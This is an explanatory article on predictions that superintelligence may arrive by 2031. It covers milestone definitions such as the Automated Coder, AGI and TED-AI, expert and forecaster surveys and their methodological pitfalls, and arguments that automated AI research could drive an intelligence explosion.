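# Predictions of superintelligence within five years, and what rapid gains would mean for economies and institutions

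## What the forecasts are about

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that clearly outperforms the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, from proving theorems to drafting contracts and running a company. Nobody has built such a system. Some researchers, company leaders and forecasters expect one within five years of December 2026, or by the end of 2031, and several of them name 2027. Most researchers who have answered surveys expect even less demanding milestones to be decades away. The gap is partly real disagreement, but it also arises because people use the same words for different events or quote one number from a forecast that contains many.

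AI models already do some work that until recently only experts could do. In November 2026 Claude, a model made by the US company Anthropic, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, noted that more proofs have followed quickly. Models also write software and pursue long tasks on a computer with little supervision, although people still direct the research at Anthropic, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

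In the 1960s, the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever", a definition that CBS News quotes in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than its makers could, that machine could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The argument leaves open how long each round would take, which is the subject of much of the present dispute. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040, according to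 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The project is a forecasting group under the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and most of the debate now uses its vocabulary.

### How models are built, and how they might build each other

A language model such as Claude is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the developer's software has the model assign a probability to every possible next word or word fragment in a stretch of text, then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the actual next word more probable. After trillions of words, the model has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. Reinforcement learning then trains it on tasks. For example, the model attempts a programming problem many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and the software adjusts the parameters to make the steps behind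 the high scores more likely. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) names two other drivers of progress: test-time compute, which means letting the model reason for longer before it answers, and agent scaffolding, the surrounding programs that give it tools and files and keep it working on a task for hours.

Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. A rule of thumb estimates pretraining compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of word fragments in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments of text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Better methods can reduce the calculation needed, so forecasters often use "effective compute", which is training compute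 multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A company that finds a way to reach the same ability with half the calculation has doubled its effective compute without buying more chips. It also needs computing power for trial experiments, and even automated researchers would have to wait for that to become available.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, while people do less and less of the work. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes a company handing a large share of its coding and experiments to its AI, so that the next, more capable model arrives sooner, takes over more of the work, and speeds up development of the one after it. Some writers use the term only for the end state. The Indian Express, for example, applies it only to a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human involvement. Under the broader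 definition, the loop has already begun in a small way, since current models help write code, design experiments and supply training data for later models. Mowshowitz points out that the loop has no single starting moment, though there may be a period in which people can see that it has begun in earnest.

An intelligence explosion is a period in which this loop compresses many years of AI progress into a year or less. The loop produces one only if each improvement comes faster than the one before. Suppose that AI capability, on some agreed scale, doubles once a year, and that automation then makes every doubling take 70 per cent as long as the last. The first doubling takes 12 months, the second 8.4 and the third 5.9. The first five take about 33 months instead of five years, and the next five take less than six months. If each doubling instead takes 20 per cent longer than the last, AI still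 helps to build AI, but progress slows. These percentages are illustrative, and the first case cannot continue for ever, because chips, experiments and perhaps intelligence itself have limits.

### The milestones

Forecasters have divided progress toward superintelligence into stages. These stages would have very different effects on a worker such as an accountant who prepares tax returns and audits small firms, partly at a desk and partly in clients' stockrooms.

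The lowest milestone is the Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The test compares AI alone with people alone. The company might still employ engineers after an AI passes, because people working with AI may do better than either alone. An Automated Coder could do the job of the programmers who write tax software, but not the job of the accountant who uses it.

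The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher. Coding is only part of AI research, which also requires choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results, a skill the field calls research taste. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places this milestone roughly where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Meeting this definition would not mean that a system could replace an accountant, since it would not need to know any tax law. But a company with such a system might build one that does know tax law much sooner than people could.

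Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most non-physical work at least as well as skilled people. It would take over an accountant's desk work, including tax returns, letters to the tax office and clients' questions. It would not do physical tasks such as counting boxes in a stockroom, and a firm with a very difficult case might still pay for the country's leading specialist.

AGI is the loosest term in the debate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, collects several rival definitions. One requires AI to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Another, common in surveys under the name "high-level machine intelligence", requires it to perform most professions as well as a typical human, though some surveys use the same name for machines that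 outperform humans at every task. A third compares a model with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, including memory and perception; on that scale GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent. There is also "transformative AI", which is defined by its effects rather than its skill and must bring about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In wargames run in 2024, participants recommended dramatically different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. The AI Futures Project has largely replaced the term with narrower ones.

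Top-expert-dominating AI, usually shortened to TED-AI, would match the leading tax specialist and top experts at virtually every other cognitive task. The AI Futures Project tests this definition by imagining the system in the present day, with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It should then be able to fully automate 95 per cent of remote jobs in the United States. It must be able to do any tenth of those jobs with half of the country's AI computing power, but it need not do them all at once, as there may not be enough chips.

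Superintelligence is a level above that. A petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants its development halted, describes it as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", and CBS News uses the same wording. The AI Futures Project replaces the vague "significantly" with a number. Its definition requires the AI to be twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional, measured in standard deviations, a statistical unit of spread. If the best accountant in a group of 30,000 is about four standard deviations above the median, a superintelligent accountant is twelve above it, a level that no human population of any realistic size would produce. It would presumably find errors, frauds and savings that the leading specialist would miss even after being told to look. The definition still does not require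 a robot, so a human accountant would keep doing the stock count until a person or an AI builds a machine for it.

This scale ranks abilities by difficulty and is only loosely a timetable. AI abilities have grown unevenly, and a company could have a system that is superhuman at AI research but mediocre at tax or at dealing with an anxious client. Writers also use "superintelligence" for lower levels of the scale. When Mowshowitz discusses the chance of superintelligence in 2027, he counts a system that can fully automate AI research, which is the second of five levels on this stricter scale. A headline date for "superintelligence" may therefore refer to a system well below the top level.

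### Existing, being in use, and changing the economy

Even when forecasters agree on a milestone, their dates can refer to different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that developed it), when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. For the accountant, these are the day a laboratory system can do the work, the day the firm buys it, and the day the pay and number of accountants visibly change.

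The first gap is already observable. In early November 2026 The Indian Express described a series of unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October and that its staff were using to speed up their work. The length of the later gap is harder to estimate. Electric power took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, whereas ChatGPT, which needed no new factories, had 100 million users within two months. Computer scientists usually forecast when the technology will exist, while economists usually forecast its economic effects. A computer scientist may therefore predict AGI by 2030 and an economist no major effect on work until 2045, and as Sarma and colleagues observe, both may be right.

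### How to read a forecast

A careful forecast is a probability distribution over dates, with some probability left for "much later" and "never". The median is the date that the forecaster considers as likely to be too early as too late, and the tails are the less likely dates at either end. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027, 50 per cent by mid-2032 and 90 per cent by 2085. (Lifland has since moved to much earlier dates.) The distribution was lopsided, with an early tail that began five years before the median and a late tail that began more than fifty years after it. Reporting only "2032" would have left out both the 10 per cent chance of arrival within eighteen months and the equal chance of a wait of about sixty years or more.

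A forecast can also change while its median stays the same. Kokotajlo, using the same model at the same time, kept the median unchanged but widened both tails, to a 9 per cent chance of a dramatic turn by the end of 2026 and a 6 per cent chance of no AGI even in 2050. And someone whose median is 2040 might still see a 20 per cent chance of arrival before the end of 2031, which is enough to matter to a government deciding whether to prepare.

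The project produces its curves by simulation. Its model has many uncertain inputs, such as how quickly computing power will grow. Each run draws a new value for every input and calculates when a milestone arrives. The probability of reaching the milestone before a given year is the share of runs that do so. The forecasters then adjust the result by judgement. Lifland moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. The project says that only some of the inputs are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses, so the smooth curves and exact percentages deserve only limited confidence.

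Many of the most striking forecasts are conditional on something else being true. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* assumes that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. The update acknowledges that this had been unclear before, and that its forecasters had been making different assumptions. The November forecasts of Lifland and colleagues also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. That assumption may well prove wrong. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI support and President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang oppose.

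To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, a reader has to estimate how likely the condition is and how likely the event is without it. If a milestone has a 60 per cent chance of arriving by 2031 without a slowdown and a 20 per cent chance with one, and the two cases are equally likely, the overall chance is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20, or 40 per cent. A forecaster who publishes the 60 per cent figure and a critic who replies with 40 per cent could therefore agree on every technical question.

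## What surveys of researchers and forecasters show

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the most detailed recent survey on when AGI might arrive, using its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The median expert gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100 and, assuming it does, an even chance of arriving by 2050. Other groups have answered similar questions with dates from 2030 to 2116. Some of that spread reflects different views of AI, but a surprising amount comes from how the question was worded and who replied.

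### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) have answered new questions every month since June 2025. The panel has 339 experts (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). According to *Introducing LEAP*, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry, 68 are economists and 119 work on AI policy. Twenty of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The same questions are also answered by 60 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public. Sarma and colleagues note that surveying the same people repeatedly helps separate real changes of mind from noise.

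An expert's profession makes little difference to the answers. The institute compared the four professions question by question and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8 per cent. Chance alone would produce about 5 per cent. Economists on this panel predict much the same as the other experts, despite their reputation as the sceptics in this debate.

Wave 8 of the survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also gives a different definition in a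 footnote, under which a commercial system must beat the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This definition requires more skill and has no cost limit. The institute's 80 per cent figure is based on the first definition.

Panellists estimated the chance that more than half of LEAP's members would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they would, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance of agreement by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance of agreement before 2100, with a median date of 2047.

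The institute's heading gives 2050 as the median forecast, but that date holds only if AGI arrives this century. Removing the condition means multiplying by 0.8:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 20 per cent
- by 2050: 0.8 × 0.50 = 40 per cent
- by 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 per cent

The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. If the probability rises steadily between those years, the overall median is about 2057.

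These products are approximate because each multiplies two medians, which may come from different people. Suppose three experts give AGI a 95, 80 and 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 60, 10 and 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2039. The medians are 80 and 25 per cent, and their product is 20 per cent. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives overall chances of 57, 8 and 12.5 per cent, so the true median is 12.5 per cent. With other numbers the product of the medians could be too low, and calculating the true median would require each expert's answers.

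A superintelligence would pass every test of skill in LEAP's definition of AGI, so someone who gives AGI a one in five chance by 2039 should normally give superintelligence a smaller chance by 2031. This inference is not certain, because LEAP also requires AGI to be on sale, affordable and recognised by half the panel, and a company could keep a much stronger system to itself for some time. Even so, the median expert in spring 2026 did not expect superintelligence within five years.

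### The dispute over "rapid progress"

A more optimistic figure from the same panel has circulated widely. The institute reported that in LEAP's first wave, in summer 2025, the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of the "rapid" scenario, one of three descriptions panellists read of the world at the end of 2030. In that scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer.

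The LEAP survey asked experts what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best match for what had happened. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, shows why this percentage is not the probability of rapid progress. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23 per cent likely, and expects 85 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 per cent if it does not. The expected share is 0.23 × 85 + 0.77 × 20, or about 35 per cent. LEAP scores answers by squared error, which rewards the expected value, so this expert should answer 35. If LEAP used absolute error, the best answer would be 20. At least one superforecaster has admitted to misreading the question, which was three and a half pages long, and it is not known how the other panellists interpreted it.

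The institute corrected its wording and said the mistake had no large effect on the report's main findings. It defended the design by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but it can count votes and score forecasters on them. titotal accepts both points but would also have asked for a plain probability, which seems right because most readers wanted that number. Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the error, also objected that even the "slow" scenario included household robots that could load a dishwasher, so every available answer assumed a good deal of progress.

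The AGI question in wave 8 also depends on a vote by the panel, though panellists do give a probability. A panellist who expects colleagues to be reluctant to recognise AGI would give a later date than one who expects them to recognise it readily, even if the two agree about the technology. Another dispute, over wave 5, was about when AI would match superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's blog post had called them "bullish" and left out the nuance in the full report.

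### Surveys of published researchers

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has questioned researchers who published in leading AI conferences and journals. Katja Grace led the surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, and kept the questions nearly identical. The surveys use "high-level machine intelligence" in its stricter sense, meaning that unaided machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This includes physical tasks, so the definition is broader than LEAP's definition of AGI.

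*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Assuming science continues without disruption, they gave a 10 per cent chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. In the next survey, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 but did not publish until September 2026, the 50 per cent date moved to 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). That date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in the 2022 survey. Between 2016 and 2024, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18, with the biggest change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT came out.

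The same researchers gave far later dates when asked about occupations rather than tasks. In 2023 they gave a 50 per cent chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116, 69 years after their date for every task. In 2024 the date was 2098, and the gap was still 56 years. This is puzzling, because an occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task could do every job. The survey team says the reason for the gap is unclear. Respondents may have pictured a self-contained piece of work when asked about tasks, and the whole job of a surgeon or head teacher when asked about occupations.

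Another pair of answers from 2023 bears more directly on superintelligence, because the idea of an intelligence explosion depends on automating AI research. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the median researcher gave a 25 per cent chance of machines doing every task by the early 2030s, but only a 5 per cent chance of an AI able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033. AI research is one of those tasks, so the first probability should not be higher than the second. Many respondents had probably not thought the two questions through together, so both the 2047 date and the 5 per cent estimate should carry less weight.

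Even the headline year depends on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. As Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, analysts must then fit a continuous curve to each response and combine the curves, and both steps require judgement. In an extreme case where half of the respondents were certain of 2035 and the other half of 2135, the average curve would stay at 50 per cent for a hundred years, and any date in that century could serve as the median.

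In 2024 AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to researchers, received 2,052 responses (about 10 per cent) and kept 1,580 of them. Staff of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the places from which the survey drew its names. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the 2023 team checked for bias and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. Such a check can compare people's known characteristics, but it cannot show whether those who never answered held different opinions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey's connections with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a threat to human existence. That criticism applies mainly to the questions on extinction, since a wish to cause alarm would not explain a forecast date as late as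 2116.

Forecasts made before 2016 are harder to compare with later ones. Respondents to a poll that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 gave roughly a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by the middle of the century. The poll used the term in its weaker sense, which covers only most professions, so its respondents were predicting an easier achievement than respondents to the AI Impacts surveys were.

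### Groups that expect it sooner

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports forecasts made in February 2026 by 59 people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a private meeting on risks to humanity's survival. It includes only attendees who agreed to share their answers. AGI meant a system that could fully automate more than 90 per cent of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. The median date was 2030 for a 25 per cent chance of AGI and 2033 for a 50 per cent chance. About 22 per cent of respondents put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50 per cent or more. The definition includes physical work, and one respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone.

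A reader who objected to the summit survey estimated that the people invited represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking on AI safety, and the organisers accepted that they had selected for concern about existential risk. Career choice also filters the sample, because somebody who expects AGI in a hundred years has little reason to make a career of preparing for it. The middle half of the summit's answers ran from 2031 to 2036. For respondents to the 2023 survey, one reader estimated from a chart that the middle half ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120.

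*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey at three AI conferences, in which the choice of conference had a statistically significant effect on every forecast. People at the conference devoted to human-level AI gave earlier dates and were more certain of them. They may also have known more about the subject, so the difference does not show which group was right.

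Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines forecasts from 421 people who had signed up to predict that year's developments, mostly after seeing posts on X or a newsletter. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The published researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey in December 2024 said 2042. Both groups were given the same definition at nearly the same time, so the twelve-year gap comes close to isolating the effect of who answers.

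In February 2026, users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can register and make forecasts, gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50 per cent chance by 2033. To count as AGI under the question they answered, a system must have some physical skill, such as being able to assemble a model car, as well as being able to converse and reason.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a more recent poll, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Of the respondents, 22 per cent said AGI already existed, 24 per cent expected it within two years, and 19 per cent expected it in three to five years. The median respondent therefore expected AGI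 between 2029 and 2031. But 52 per cent also said AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18 per cent must have either expected both the breakthrough and AGI by 2031 or given inconsistent answers.

Cybernews also asked about superintelligence, which it defined as AI that considerably exceeds the best human experts across many intellectual fields. Only 6 per cent thought it existed, 21 per cent expected it in six to ten years and 13 per cent in more than 25. With 103 respondents, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about eight points on the 22 per cent figure. A poll this small is a poor guide to the whole field, but it suggests that a fair number of researchers think AGI, loosely defined, is here or close.

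| Who answered | When | Milestone | Date for a 50 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | Every occupation fully automatable | 2098 |
| Volunteer forecasters of 2025 progress | About the start of 2025 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2030 |
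| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Over 90 per cent of 2025 roles automatable | 2033 |
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | AGI, with some physical skill | 2033 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | 2050 if it comes before 2100; about 2057 overall |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | As for LEAP experts | 2047 if it comes before 2100 |
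| Researchers in the Cybernews poll | October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person at many intellectual tasks | 2029–2031 (middle respondent) |

### How accurate the forecasters have been

None of these dates has arrived, but some of the same people have made shorter-term forecasts that others can check. Experts have mostly underestimated progress on tests of AI ability. In late 2025 LEAP's experts forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median forecast was 14 per cent for 2026 and 33 per cent for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The miss amounted to only about three problems, because the set had 15. The 2026 forecast implied about two correct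 answers, and the model got five. The institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other tests, including one of competition mathematics.

In Wave 8, experts forecast time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person needs. On a benchmark run by the research organisation METR, the best model when the survey opened could complete 1.5-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Within three weeks, the best result had risen by about 84 per cent of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year. Part of the jump reflects when METR tested the model and published the result, and some panellists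 may have answered after seeing it.

The experts' longer forecast on the same benchmark looks hard to square with their forecast for the end of 2026. They gave an even chance of eight-hour tasks by 2030, while the superforecasters said 2028. Rising from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months, ending in December 2026, means doubling about every seven months. If tasks then took until 2030 to reach eight hours, the doubling time would stretch to between two and a half and three years. The experts either expected a sharp slowdown from January 2027 or had not compared their two answers.

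LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025 on whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. The median forecast was 60 per cent. The most confident quarter gave 81 per cent or more, and the least confident quarter gave 30 per cent or less. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis settled the question in November 2026. That outcome is consistent with the median, but the proof came early. If the chance were the same every year and added up to 60 per cent by the end of 2040, it would have been about 7 per cent for the first fourteen months. Starting from 81 per cent raises that to only 12 per cent, so on this simple assumption a proof this early would have seemed unlikely even to the optimists.

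Some forecasts have also been too early, most visibly those from company leaders. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought it "increasingly likely" that AI would exceed any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimates that real progress has run at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025. Respondents to a 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues expected that 40 per cent of the tasks people do for pay could feasibly be automated by 2023. Nobody has measured feasibility in a comparable way, but generative AI assisted with only about 4 per cent of American work hours in November 2024. Although adoption lags behind ability, the 40 per cent forecast looks premature.

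Short-term accuracy does not show who will forecast best over the long term. Epoch AI found that people with short and long timelines made about equally accurate predictions for 2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. On the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, subject experts and superforecasters did equally well overall. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated benchmark scores, which is a reason to expect the next score to be higher than predicted. These underestimates are much weaker evidence about AGI, because a model can pass a test years before it can do the job the test imitates.

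### Opinion since November 2026

Every survey here predates the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. LEAP's next two waves covered other subjects, first the risks of AI in May and June and then its benefits, so we can only infer how far opinion has moved since.

Experts have tended to revise their forecasts slowly. In wave 8, the institute repeated a question from nine months earlier about how important AI would likely be by 2040, using a ten-level scale on which electricity is level 8 and the rise of humans is level 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most participants stayed within one level of their first answer, even though AI progressed rapidly between the two surveys.

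AI Impacts' surveys show larger shifts, although different people answer each time. The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved twelve years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and another five between late 2023 and late 2024. If the news from mathematics had as strong an effect as the arrival of ChatGPT, and LEAP's experts moved their forecasts twelve years earlier, their unconditional median for AGI would be about 2045. Even after such a large shift, the typical expert would be far from predicting superintelligence by 2031.

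The chance that experts give to AGI arriving early may have changed more than their median date. Wave 8 implies roughly a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, and a panellist could double that figure without moving their median date very far. Forecasts on the mathematical questions from before November are obsolete. The spring survey is probably still a fair guide to the order of magnitude for AGI, with dates somewhat later than the same experts would give today.

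## The case for superintelligence by 2030

Most people who expect superintelligence by about 2030 accept that current models are worse than skilled humans at most jobs. But they expect that once AI can do AI research, it will build systems that can do all the other jobs. They therefore care less about how well a model drafts contracts than about how much AI companies still need human researchers.

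### From AI research to every other field

The argument starts with code, because AI systems are software. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 455* that models have become better at writing complicated real-world code, and much better at carrying out a chain of tasks without human oversight, such as writing a program and then testing it. Clark accepts that every benchmark has flaws and relies on many of them showing the same trend.

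Research also takes good judgment about which experiments to run, and people who hold this view expect models to acquire it within months or a few years. A company could then run a vast number of copies of its best researcher, all working day and night. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects such a workforce to make as much progress in one year as OpenAI made in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

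Patel argues that better AI research would also make AI better at jobs such as law and film editing, because learning methods are general. Researchers invented the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, but it also turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and those models are now useful in many other fields. GPT-6 cannot edit Patel's videos, but it does almost everything better than GPT-3 did. Patel expects another jump of that size to produce systems that are about as general as people and then quickly surpass them.

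Each step in this argument can be plausible and the conclusion still doubtful. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that AI takes over AI research by 2029, an 80 per cent chance that this compresses many years of progress into one, and an 80 per cent chance that the gains then spread to every field. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent. If each step has a 60 per cent chance, the result is 22 per cent. Forecasters differ by about as much. In a debate that Patel published in November 2026 as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a more than 50 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The researcher Ege Erdil gave about 20 per cent, and the two agreed that this was not a huge difference.

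### Why AI research may suit models better than mathematics

Early in 2026 Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel (2026) instead expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. Patel expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Patel calls this superintelligence, though on the AI Futures Project's scale it is closer to top-expert-dominating AI, which is one level below superintelligence.

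Progress in mathematics did much to persuade Patel. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could solve almost none of the problems from a high-school competition. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By autumn 2026 an OpenAI system had solved a Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours.

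The philosopher Toby Ord points out that AI is automating proofs but that there is little evidence it can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Patel accepts this but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. The limitation should also matter less in AI research. Mathematicians value a proof mainly for the understanding it brings, so a machine that settled thousands of minor conjectures would leave much of their work undone. An AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and can use a trick that works even if nobody understands why. Patel adds that the past fifteen years of progress required little new theory.

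The AI researcher Sholto Douglas has told Patel that people could have invented the transformer, for example, two years earlier than they did. Many researchers already knew about attention before the 2017 paper. This technique lets a model draw on information from distant parts of a text and makes training easier to run in parallel. If the missing step was to combine known ideas and keep trying, a tireless system that had read the whole literature might have taken it sooner. But a system working in 2015 would not have known which combination was right, so it would have had to test many wrong ones too, and each test would have taken computing time.

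Cindy Wu, replying to Patel on X, objected that most of the work of building AGI is defining what to measure. A model trained to raise a score may do so without acquiring the ability the score should reflect. Patel replied that AI research already has good measures. One is loss, or how badly a model predicts the next word, on text it has not seen. Others could test how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on texts written before 1700 could work out general relativity. A genuine advance should show up on many of these measures at once, which makes any single one harder to exploit.

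Wu also argued that someone must supply the training data. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets from 2019 to 2026 with model architectures from the same years, and found that the data explained more of the improvement in pretraining. The data had improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can produce both without expertise in other fields, so an AI that could do their job could presumably do this too. The result is less informative about reinforcement learning, where a model learning to do legal work needs a person or system that can tell good legal work from bad.

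### The AI Futures Project's forecast

Three days before Patel's essay, Lifland and colleagues published a more precise forecast. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, although the group wants one.

The main cause of the change was a METR report, which estimated that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. That implies AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7 if one multiplies or 1.8 if one adds, and Lifland and colleagues use 1.7. This is a much larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power. In the scenario *AI 2027*, progress reaches this pace five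 months later.

The forecasters then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date it gives | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating research taste | July or September 2027 | The recent pace continues, with no further speed-up from automation |
| Extrapolating labour uplift | Mid-2028 | Employees' estimates of their own uplift are sound and keep growing exponentially |
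| Extrapolating automation levels | Late 2027 | The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles keeps rising on trend |
| Extrapolating uplift per point of capability | July or December 2027 | Each further point raises uplift by a steadily growing factor |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Some time in 2027 | Better software alone can drive an intelligence explosion |
| Filtering the AI Futures Model | February 2027 | The model is broadly right, and AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast |

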